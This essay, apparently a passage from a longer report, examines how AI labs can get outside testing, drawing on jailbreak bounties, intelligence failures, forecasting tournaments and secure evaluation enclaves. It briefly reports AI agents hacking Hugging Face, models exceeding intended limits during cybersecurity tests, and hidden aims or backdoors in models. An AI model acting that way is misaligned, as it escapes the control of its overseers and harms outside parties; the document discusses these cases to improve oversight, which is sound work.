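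According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic later raised the rewards for attacks that worked on every question, reduced them for narrower ones, and added 5% for each especially detailed answer. The team also gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria, which improved their submissions. Some users may have joined just to get free access to the model, so the team counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers.

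These changes made the bounty better at finding one kind of flaw, but they don't help a tester who finds another kind. If the sociologist reported the model's bad advice to clinics, he would have no forbidden question to answer and no level to pass. A company could offer money for any important problem that nobody had thought of, but somebody would have to decide which problems were important, and the sociologist wouldn't know in advance whether his month of work would earn anything.

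### Triage and reports written by AI

Reports cost money to read even when they are worthless. Of the 1,189 reports in Hack the Pentagon, 88% were invalid, duplicates or otherwise not counted as new flaws. The Defense Department's permanent channel for reporting flaws, open to researchers worldwide, had received nearly 3,000 reports by the time USDS described it. Slightly more than 100 were about high- or critical-severity flaws, though many of the others may have been about real but minor problems.

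Anthropic's invited round had a much better ratio, with Sharma and colleagues excluding 28 of 113 reports (about 25%). Selecting the participants may have helped, but the task was also specific enough that people could tell whether they had succeeded before they wrote to Anthropic.

According to the Pentagon's fact sheet, triage on this scale normally takes hundreds of hours. If each of the 1,189 reports had taken half an hour to assess, triage would have taken about 595 hours, or 4.3 hours for each new flaw. If the number of other reports grew fivefold while the good reports stayed the same, each new flaw would require almost 20 hours of reading, even though the hackers who found the flaws were no better or worse than before.

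This is roughly what happened to curl, a free program that a small team maintains and a huge number of devices use to transfer data. People hoping for a payment began using chatbots to write reports of flaws that did not exist, and each report looked professional enough that someone had to check it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, added a question about whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning these reporters did not work well because they could open new accounts the next day, though shaming them in public helped a little.

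The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved them to GitHub, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes the project's new warning to anyone who sends in rubbish: "We will ban you and ridicule you in public". The same page notes that Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. In *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, his slides for a talk that February, Stenberg (2026) wrote that AI "gives us the worst and the best". Even if he had been able to enforce it, a ban on AI-written reports would therefore have kept the project from learning about some real flaws.

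curl kept its programme open but responded to the flood of junk reports by ending payments. This drives away people who send junk for profit, but it may also drive away skilled people who need to be paid. Organisations can instead make a bounty private, because people who had to apply for a place have something to lose. Junk reports therefore give organisations a reason unrelated to spies or leaks to close their programmes to strangers.

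AI labs can check reports more easily than curl can, because a jailbreak happens on the lab's own computers and the lab can look up the conversation. Participants in Anthropic's invited round had to supply their message IDs, and when a report passed on at least two questions, staff retrieved the original exchange and graded it again. An invented jailbreak would fail that check almost immediately. Claude did much of the initial grading, which kept the cost down.

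Automatic grading works when the lab has written the questions and knows roughly what a harmful answer contains. That gives labs a financial reason to keep their bounties narrow, especially as the number of reports grows. A person would still need to read the sociologist's report on clinics carefully, and it would wait in the same queue as the reports chatbots wrote that week.

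## What intelligence agencies learned about dissent among cleared analysts

Intelligence agencies mostly can't get second opinions from strangers, as organisations that run bug bounties can, because they show their evidence only to people with clearances. If all of those people share a mistaken assumption, one of them has to correct it, or the agency has to clear an outsider who can. An AI lab that shares a helpful-only model with a few vetted testers has much the same problem. American agencies have been trying to solve it since at least the 1970s, and public inquiries into their failures have left an unusually full record.

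### The Iraq estimate

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for policymakers, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded the following March, and its search teams found no active programmes or significant stockpiles. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements on these weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported.

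The most detailed public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Committee staff interviewed more than 200 people and found that most of the key judgements in the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. The committee put much of the blame on "group think", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for people adjusting their opinions to match what they believe the rest of the group thinks.

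The analysts expected Iraq to restart its weapons programmes once UN inspectors left in 1998, and they interpreted later evidence to fit that expectation. When Iraq bought equipment through front companies, they took the secrecy as a sign of weapons work, although Iraq bought harmless goods in the same way. They tended to believe informants who reported weapons and to assume that those who denied them were lying or ignorant. When evidence was missing, they concluded that Iraq was hiding it, so it is hard to think of anything Iraq could have done to change their minds.

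The analysts also based judgements on earlier judgements. They estimated that Iraq might have as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agents, largely because they thought it had been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They thought that largely because a particular tanker truck was present. If each of three such steps has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 34% (0.7³). The analysts did not tell their readers that the uncertainty grew with each step.

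From the spring of 2001, cleared analysts disagreed about whether Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium or to make ordinary rockets. The CIA favoured the uranium explanation and tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department, which employed the government's nuclear experts. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," a CIA analyst told the committee's staff. The Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the CIA and the wider intelligence community, said he had not known about the disagreement until September 2002.

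A clearance did not guarantee access to the evidence either. The CIA had information that cast doubt on two of the main sources for Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants, but most biological weapons analysts at other agencies never saw it. The most important source was a defector code-named Curveball, whom the Americans knew mainly through another country's reports.

The agencies wrote the estimate in less than three weeks and did not show the draft to outside experts. A senior official told the committee that outsiders would have been an "amen chorus", because "there was nobody out there with different views". The agencies could have used red teams or devil's advocates, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had used them to ask whether Iraq had active weapons programmes at all. The CIA asked contractors to study the tubes but gave them one day and only its own information,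 which the committee counted as another symptom of group think.

### Bad sources, political pressure or too many similar people

The agencies had no human source reporting on these weapons from inside Iraq after 1998. A more varied group of analysts would have had the same satellite pictures and defectors, so they could not have supplied the missing facts. But they might have been more willing to admit that they didn't have them, which would have been much better than writing that Iraq "has" the weapons.

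Political pressure is harder to assess. CNN (2004) reported that the Senate committee found no evidence that it had caused the errors, though members disagreed about whether analysts had felt pressure. The presidential commission also found that the agencies had not changed any judgement for political reasons, though it acknowledged that "pervasive conventional wisdom" had affected their analysis (*Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs*, excerpted by OnTheIssues). But the Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) cites a story deep in the commission's report about two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. Moving two analysts would be enough to teach their colleagues to keep quiet, even if no politician had asked for the moves.

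The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* objected that neither inquiry had examined whether Bush and his aides misrepresented the intelligence they received. The Senate committee later examined this, and its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said the administration had repeatedly presented unsubstantiated intelligence as fact, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. Leaders can exaggerate a report without having influenced its writers, so this finding doesn't explain why the estimate was wrong.

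Walter Slocombe, a member of the commission, said the agencies had resisted political pressure to link Iraq to al-Qaeda, according to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*. If analysts could resist pressure on that subject, their claims about Iraq's weapons probably owed more to sincere belief than to pressure. Slocombe also said the agencies had never asked what the evidence would look like if Saddam Hussein had no such weapons programmes.

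Jones and Silberzahn (2013), in *Constructing Cassandra*, trace four surprises for the CIA between 1947 and 2001 (the Cuban missile crisis, the Iranian revolution, the Soviet collapse and the attacks of 11 September 2001) to the agency's identity and culture. They argue that the CIA recruited people who were too much alike, relied too heavily on secrets, treated human affairs as if they were a science, demanded consensus and was too eager to please policymakers, so it failed to notice some warnings and discarded others. A Cassandra, named after the figure in Greek myth, is someone whose correct warnings are not believed.

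In a harsh review of Jones and Silberzahn's book, CIA historian Burkett (2017) argues that its picture of the workforce is decades out of date and that its Cassandras are unconvincing. One of them, John McCone, suspected in 1962 that the Soviet Union would take a risk in Cuba, but he was the agency's director, and he admitted that his hunch was worth little without hard evidence. Burkett also complains that the book ignores the CIA's successes. He has a stake in defending his employer, but this objection is serious. If the agency was just as uniform when it was right, a list of failures can't show that uniformity caused them. The list also leaves out people whose unpopular warnings turned out to be wrong.

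The Iraq case supports the narrower claim that people who share an assumption can stop testing it, even when experts elsewhere in government disagree. Recruiting a more varied group of analysts might have helped, but the CIA could also have invited Energy Department experts to its test.

### Team B

In 1976 the agencies tried bringing in outsiders, after badly underestimating the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a historical study by Raymond Garthoff, the 1964 estimate was 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970. The actual number was 1,371. Air Force intelligence had dissented with a higher forecast of 600 to 900, which was also too low.

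The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, suspected that the estimates were still too low and asked for a competing analysis. William Colby, the CIA director, rejected the idea, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it. The agencies gave three outside panels access to the same data as their own analysts. One panel studied missile accuracy, another studied air defence, and the third studied what the Soviet leaders wanted. "Team B" usually refers to the third panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

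The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) approved of using outsiders and found that the two technical panels had made a constructive contribution, with give and take. It was much more critical of the panel on Soviet objectives, because the members came from "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion" and choosing them had "predetermined" the outcome. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Somebody then leaked the panel's conclusions to the press.

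Three senators on the committee added their own views, two defending the panel and one opposing the exercise. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought a one-sided team was reasonable because the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been wrong. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited people who doubted that the United States was behind in missiles. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking which side was right about the Soviet Union. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker, and pointed out that the official process already allowed agencies to dissent. Wallop replied that dissenters had long been limited to small footnotes.

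Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the 1976 estimate proved wrong, always by exaggerating the danger. For example, Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B also described a relentless build-up when Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. When the agencies found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, Team B treated the lack of evidence as ominous, much as the Iraq analysts would a generation later.

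Garthoff had worked on Soviet estimates and later helped negotiate arms control with Moscow, a policy Team B's supporters distrusted, so he is not a neutral judge. Pipes defended the panel ten years later in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the analytical faults it identified, such as viewing each weapons programme in isolation, still affect American assessments. The panel could be right about those faults even if it was wrong about the number of bombers. Pulcini, in *Breaking the ONE*, notes that the panel's hard-line membership has strongly shaped its reputation.

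The board seems to have mistakenly corrected for an old error. The agencies had guessed too low in the 1960s, so the board recruited people who would guess higher. But Garthoff says the official estimates from then on generally overstated the Soviet threat, so the new team was pushing up estimates that were already too high. He thinks the agencies needed a more imaginative "Team C". They would have had a better chance of getting one if the board had chosen outsiders who disagreed with one another as well as with the CIA.

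### The Red Cell and the rules after Iraq

The CIA created a permanent unit for unconventional thinking, the Red Cell, just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its small staff write short papers that challenge accepted views or explore unlikely possibilities. In a 2010 paper that WikiLeaks published, they considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

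Members of the Red Cell have clearances, so the CIA can show them secret evidence without adding a security risk. But most of them are intelligence officers, which limits how much their outlook can differ from their colleagues'. The unit can also help only if people use it, and it was already a year old when the agencies wrote the Iraq estimate. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often its papers were right or changed a decision. Such a count would be hard to make because a paper on an unlikely event can be useful even if the event never happens.

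The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence and required the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis, or "red-team analysis", where appropriate. The law also required the director to appoint someone to whom analysts in the director's office could complain about bias or political interference. Such a person could have helped the two analysts who doubted Curveball, although an official complaint might not have saved their jobs.

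Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets standards for everyday analysis. Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. The revised directive also assigns numerical ranges to words of probability, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. These rules address many of the faults in the Iraq estimate. However, an analyst can follow all of them and still leave out an alternative that never occurred to her.

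### Assigned and sincere dissent

An agency can order someone to disagree, but the psychologist Charlan Nemeth has found that sincere dissent works better. In experiments published in 2001, Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing a devil's advocate, whom the experimenters had told to argue the other side. The sincere dissenter prompted more original solutions, even when the devil's advocate really held the view she was arguing for and the others knew it. In a related study, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

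One explanation is that people see a devil's advocate as someone doing a job, so they answer the points and move on. A colleague who risks being disliked for her opinion may make them wonder whether she knows something. Assigned dissent can still help. Charles Schwenk pooled earlier laboratory studies in 1990 and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's advice alone. Most experiments of this kind use students and last an hour or two, so they provide little evidence about what happens when someone dissents among the same colleagues for years.

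Agencies also teach analysts structured techniques that are supposed to make them reconsider their conclusions without needing a dissenter. In the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists several explanations, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Slocombe thought this exercise was missing from the analysis on Iraq.

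Tests of this technique have been disappointing. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with a known correct answer. Half had just learned the technique and used it, while the others worked however they liked. The untrained group was slightly more accurate. An earlier experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the technique reduced people's tendency to favour their first idea, but only among participants with no experience of intelligence work.

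Statistical methods improved accuracy much more than teaching each analyst to question her own conclusions. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged several analysts' independent answers, which cut the average error by 61%.

### Forecasters without clearances

IARPA, the research agency for American intelligence, tested this idea in a tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five teams forecast world events, such as whether a government would fall before a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won easily. It recruited thousands of volunteers, most of whom had no access to secrets. The project called the best 2% each year "superforecasters".

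IARPA measured accuracy with Brier scores, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the scorer squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome for both "yes" and "no", then adds the two results. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens (2 × 0.2²) and 1.28 if it doesn't (2 × 0.8²). AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* places the middle of the field at about 0.32, the average score of a person who is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time. The best superforecasters scored about 0.13, roughly what someone would average by being 93% confident and right 93% of the time.

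US agencies were meanwhile running a classified prediction market, in which cleared analysts traded on the probability of events. Seth Goldstein, the tournament's manager at IARPA, and colleagues compared the two groups' forecasts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market. Many people have since repeated the claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than analysts who had secret information.

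The comparison did not show that, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project. They explain that the winning method combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, and that nobody compared superforecasters alone with the analysts. The popular figure seems to come from a November 2013 newspaper column by David Ignatius. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then, so he may have been relying on some other result.

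technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, argue that part of the gap came from the way the project combined its forecasts. The winning formula gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. There is a good reason for that last step. If several people with different information each think an event has a 70% chance, then together they have grounds for more confidence than any one of them. Squaring the odds, for instance, would turn 70% into about 84%. The analysts' market had no such help. When the project's volunteers used a different method, the result changed.

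| How the project combined its volunteers' forecasts | Accuracy compared with the analysts' classified market |
|---|---|
| Best of the formulas tried | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Simple average | Notably worse |

Goldstein and colleagues identified the best formula only after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate how well that formula works. This probably made little difference, because several other formulas did almost as well.

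The scoring may also have favoured the volunteers. Goldstein and colleagues averaged the daily scores for each question over the days it stayed open. Suppose a question is due to stay open for 100 days, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the event will happen on day 10 and no chance of it afterwards. If the event happens, the question closes and her first ten forecasts determine her whole score. If it doesn't, those forecasts make up a tenth of her score. She can therefore expect a better score by forecasting 53% for the first ten days (about 0.09, where lower is better) than by giving her true estimate of 10% (about 0.16). The project rewarded its survey forecasters under this rule, while the analysts' market used a different rule without this incentive.

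In the middle row of the table, where both groups used prediction markets, volunteers reading the news did about as well as analysts who could also read secret reports. There are several possible reasons. IARPA presumably had to choose questions that the public could follow, which would leave out many of the questions where secret information helps most. Analysts could answer questions outside their own fields, so an expert on East Africa might have been guessing about the rouble. A white paper quoted in the discussion under the post by technicalities and colleagues says that classified markets have too few traders to work well, and that people tend to trust information more because it is secret.

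The classified market may still have improved on the agencies' usual work. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared it with 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and found the market more accurate. But the reports mostly expressed likelihoods in words, so five other analysts had to estimate the probabilities the writers meant. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) objected that these estimates closely tracked the five analysts' own opinions, so the comparison may partly have measured their forecasting skill. The market's traders were also volunteers and may not have been typical.

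*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that choosing forecasters with excellent records mattered much more than choosing between a market and a poll. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report that the intelligence agencies sponsored crowd forecasting from 2010 to 2020 but struggled to make it a regular part of their analysis.

### What carries over to testing AI models

The Good Judgment volunteers could forecast well without clearances because newspapers contained much of what they needed. An outside tester needs access to the model, because even with good judgement the sociologist can't learn from the news how an unreleased checkpoint will answer a clinic's receptionist. The forecasting results are therefore weak evidence that labs can do without giving outsiders access. They are a better reason not to assume that the people with the most secret information will make the best predictions,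 for instance about how the public will misuse a model after launch.

Averaging doesn't carry over to red-teaming either. It improves forecasts because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose nine red-teamers think there is a 5% chance that a model has a certain serious flaw, and a tenth, who has found it, says 90%. The average is 13.5%, and relying on it would lead the lab to badly underestimate the risk. The lab should instead read her transcript and try to reproduce the result.

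Assigned dissent is probably less of a handicap in red-teaming than it was in Nemeth's experiments, because a jailbreak works whether the person who wrote it sincerely distrusts the model or is just doing her job. Sincerity matters more when testers have to judge something that no single transcript can settle, such as whether the model is safe enough to release.

Team B's record suggests a similar division. Its technical panels argued productively with the agencies, while the panel on Soviet intentions mostly restated what its members already believed. Whether a model has hidden aims is more like the question of Soviet intentions. If a lab asks only people who are convinced that models scheme, or only people who think the idea is absurd, their findings will probably match what they believed before testing.

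The Iraq case also shows what can go wrong after a lab admits a tester. Cleared analysts did not see the doubts about Curveball, and the director did not hear about the argument over the tubes for more than a year. Likewise, a tester who passes every check may still not learn which safeguards were on during her tests, or her objections may never reach the people who decide on the launch.

Even outsiders with good access may not be believed. In their estimate, the agencies had named a vaccine institute at Amiriyah as a possible site for making biological weapons. UN inspectors, who did not need American clearances, went there after returning to Iraq in November 2002 and found no sign of weapons work. The analysts decided that the inspectors were too inexperienced to see through Iraqi deception. Engineers at a lab could likewise decide that the sociologist doesn't know enough about language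 models to have found a real flaw.

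## Ways to get outside views without giving up security

An outsider may find flaws that a team of specialists would miss, but may also be more likely to leak what they see. A lab can weigh the benefit against the risk by putting a number on each, and even made-up numbers help it see which precautions matter most.

### The price of two outsiders

The ten specialists in the earlier coverage example find about 88 of a model's 100 flaws. Replacing two of them with outsiders raises that to about 96. If each specialist has a 0.2% chance of leaking something and each outsider a 1% chance, the replacement also raises the chance of at least one leak from 2.0% (1 − 0.998¹⁰) to about 3.5% (1 − 0.998⁸ × 0.99²).

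On average, the swap leads to about 8.5 more flaws found and 0.016 more leaks, so it is worthwhile if a leak does less harm than about 530 missed flaws (8.5 ÷ 0.016). A screenshot of a chat with a guarded model surely does less harm than that, but a stolen copy of a helpful-only model may do much more.

The lab can reduce the harm from leaks by limiting what the outsiders receive. Suppose that giving them a checkpoint with its safeguards on makes a leak from them a tenth as harmful, but makes them half as likely to find each flaw. The last two columns of the table show the number of flaws found minus the average harm from leaks, with harm measured in missed flaws.

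| Team | Flaws found | Net result if a full-access leak is as bad as 100 missed flaws | Net result if it is as bad as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 specialists | 88 | 86 | 68 |
| 8 specialists, 2 outsiders with full access | 96 | 93 | 60 |
| 8 specialists, 2 outsiders with limited access | 92 | 90 | 74 |

If leaks are fairly harmless, the lab does best by giving the outsiders full access. If a leak is as bad as 1,000 missed flaws, the mixed team is the best of the three with limited access but the worst with full access. With limited access, its average harm from leaks is slightly lower than the all-specialist team's (18 compared with 20), because two fewer people can leak the dangerous version.

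Nobody seems to have measured whether outsiders really leak more often than specialists. If they don't, the case for including them is stronger.

### Match the access to the question

A lab should work out what each question requires before deciding how closely to vet the person asking it. Charnock and colleagues offer a starting point with three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time.

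| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions and the chain of thought | System prompt, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Adds a detailed account of the lab's test methods | At least 20 business days | Big jumps in capability |
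| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and safety filters | Adds the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Cases where the launch depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues think labs could clearly offer AL2 today. But AL1 already includes helpful-only models, so a lab that saved its strictest checks for AL3 would give those models to people it had barely vetted.

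The lab also needs to sort access by how much damage a leak or misuse could do. The sociologist can study the model's advice to clinics with the safeguards on, and a hacker trying to break the safeguards can also work with them on. The biosecurity specialist needs the helpful-only version, which calls for closer vetting. A researcher who studies activations has the deepest access, but she may pose less risk than the specialist if she works through an interface that keeps the weights on the lab's servers.

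Access tiers cost money because the lab has to build and maintain several versions of a model. Also, if the people who most distrust a lab are the hardest to vet, they will get the guarded version, which looks safest and hides flaws like the one SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff can then dismiss these critics' findings by saying they never saw the real model.

Extra documents don't fully make up for weak access. Charnock and colleagues point out that some flaws, such as backdoors, are very hard to find from outside, even for someone who can read the whole training dataset. A right of referral is a better remedy. If the sociologist sees something odd in the guarded version, he could ask for a vetted tester to investigate it in a more sensitive version, and the lab would have to tell him what the tester found.

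European rules also limit how far a lab can rely on giving outsiders a guarded version of its model. Charnock and colleagues interpret the EU's code of practice as probably requiring labs that sign it to give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards.

### Secure the room as well as the person

A lab can also make it harder for anyone to cause a leak. Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for every threat they identify except model manipulation. The table shows some of these controls.

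| Threat | Technical controls | Procedures and contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | A workspace from which nobody can export files | Session logs, and a duty to destroy data afterwards |
| Safety bypass | Restricted access to training components | A limited testing period and agreed rules for disclosure |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving the workspace | Security training and prompt reporting of incidents |
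| Credential compromise | Hardware security keys and the least access that the task needs | Monitoring for unusual activity |
| Access persistence | Logins that expire automatically | A checklist for when testing ends |

Hurel and colleagues make the lab responsible for all the technical controls, and the lab and testers jointly responsible for most of the others. A lab that is short of time can therefore build the workspace months before it knows who will use it.

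However, a lab that controls the room can watch the tests. If it sees an evaluator's questions, it could train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the evaluator's results much less useful. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne address this problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), arguing that current methods do too little to protect evaluators.

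In the summer of 2026, Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits, tried to protect both sides at once. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, without showing Google its prompts or receiving the model's weights:

1. Google and AVERI approved the code that would run. Each could hide trade secrets in its own code, as long as the hidden parts used only approved functions and had no route to the network.
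2. They loaded the code into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware produced evidence that the approved code was running.
3. The model's weights and AVERI's prompts entered the enclave in encrypted form.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. An enclave could therefore help a foreign institute contribute local knowledge without revealing it to the lab or getting a copy of the model.

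The pilot was a large improvement on a 2024 trial, which used the old GPT-2 model and five rows of test data. But it fell short of its own design. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, and Google's services helped verify the evidence from the hardware, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model also fitted on a single chip, while the largest models need many. The encryption should slow computing by less than 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. AVERI published no safety score, so the public learned that the method can work but not how safe the model is.

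An enclave is probably better suited to a fixed set of prompts than to red-teaming, because both sides have to approve the code in advance, and a red-teamer often decides what to ask only after reading the model's last answer.

The low-tech alternative is to bring testers to the lab. Brundage and colleagues compare this with company mergers, in which a "clean team" reads a rival's secrets in a closed room and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. METR did something similar in August 2026, when three researchers spent six days at OpenAI using about 1,300 transcripts to investigate how its agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. However, the agreed scope excluded one of the most important questions, which was how the behaviour had arisen during training. A lab has less reason to refuse such questions when testers work in a secure room, but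 it can still refuse them.

### Let someone else choose or pay

None of these controls affects whom the lab invites. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more truthfully after researchers stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors and added spot checks. AI labs could let someone else choose the testers and still pay for them. According to MINT Research, Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI and used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select".

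Money for independent assessments could come from a pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* uses the German TÜV, a family of inspection bodies, as its model. Brundage and colleagues also mention industry levies, regulator-run funds, and payment by insurers or business customers.

A pool need not be expensive. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000. If six companies each had four such audits a year at $450,000 per audit, the total would be $10.8 million, or $1.8 million per company. That is less than 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and the biggest labs earn far more.

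Insurers are worth considering because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they care mainly about harms they would have to pay for, which may not include subtly bad advice to clinics. Two of Brundage's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists among AVERI's funders.

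It is hard for an evaluator to avoid every tie to AI companies. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of their models and donations from their other employees. Limiting how much an evaluator depends on any one client is also difficult. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. An AI evaluator would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and there may not be that many leading labs willing to hire it.

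Taking the choice of evaluator away from labs does more for independence than for viewpoint diversity. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of the most capable models. If a central body assigned tests at random among their employers, labs could no longer choose a lenient evaluator, but people from other fields, such as sociologists, would still be left out. The body would have to recruit evaluators as well as assign them, and its staff would have blind spots too.

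### Let outsiders write the questions

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outside assessments can confirm a lab's claims, bring independent methods and add expertise. These can be valuable, but mostly for questions the lab has already asked. An outsider with an unusual question can sometimes get an answer without access to the model.

Suppose the sociologist wants to know whether the model, without safeguards, would help a receptionist hide a clinic's mistakes from patients. He could write the scenarios and explain what a bad answer would look like. The biosecurity specialist, who already has the helpful-only model, could run the scenarios, remove anything dangerous from the answers and send him the rest. Apollo Research has proposed a simpler arrangement for testing checkpoints during training, in which the evaluator supplies a fixed set of tests and the lab runs them.

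This arrangement poses little security risk, but it is slow. If each exchange takes a day, a three-week testing period allows about 15 rounds, while someone with direct access could have hundreds. The person running the tests may also overlook a strange answer or remove the detail that mattered most. Answers about clinics probably need little redaction, so the arrangement should work well for the sociologist. It would work much worse for an outsider with a new idea about pathogens, because most of the text they got back would be redacted.

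Someone should therefore check the redactions. For audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor confirm in writing that a shortened public report is fair, and that an arbitrator settle disputes about what to remove. The same rules could apply between a specialist and an outsider. Brundage and colleagues would also let people without accreditation do limited technical work under a lead auditor, who takes responsibility for the whole audit. A lead auditor who wanted a wider range of views could recruit a sociologist this way without asking the lab to treat the sociologist as an auditor.

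### Help small groups meet the requirements

Some outsiders need direct access, and many would fail a security review because of problems that money could fix. Hurel and colleagues want labs to assess evaluators' security before granting access. A large organisation can presumably pass, but a group of three researchers in Nairobi may have no security officer and nowhere safe to store transcripts. A lab or a public fund could lend them locked-down laptops and pay for training.

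A fund could also pay for security clearances. A Top Secret investigation costs only 1% or 2% as much as a basic audit, but the wait is eight months, so the fund would have to start the process long before anyone knew which model the person would test. It could do little for the researchers in Nairobi, because US clearances are normally for citizens and export controls may restrict what foreigners can see. They would need an arrangement that requires no clearance, such as an enclave.

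Funding can make outside red-teamers dependent on a lab in a new way. If one lab pays for a group's laptops, training and clearances, the group has a lot to lose by falling out with it, which is a good reason for the money to come from a pooled fund.

Labs can also fairly object that every extra group is another place where something can go wrong. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond their intended limits during cybersecurity tests at two outside partners. Suppose each testing organisation has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then about 23% with 5 organisations and about 54% with 15.

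A shared testing facility would avoid some of this risk, since 15 groups could use one well-defended network instead of running their own. But a mistake there could affect everyone at once, as the incidents at the testing vendor shared by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta suggest. Small groups that only need a chat window should probably not run networks for AI agents.

### Protect people nobody invited

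Some of the most unusual testers will never be on any list of testers. They find flaws while using public models and then have to decide whether to report them. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem.

A safe harbour can give outside testers more confidence. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith, and a technical one protects those people from losing their accounts. According to Princeton CITP, Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told a workshop at Princeton that AI lacks the protections of this kind that software security has.

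Brundage and colleagues would protect only people who follow published rules, disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. They also want the developer or the auditor, or both, to be liable for harm. Labs can publish testing permissions and promise not to retaliate without waiting for a law.

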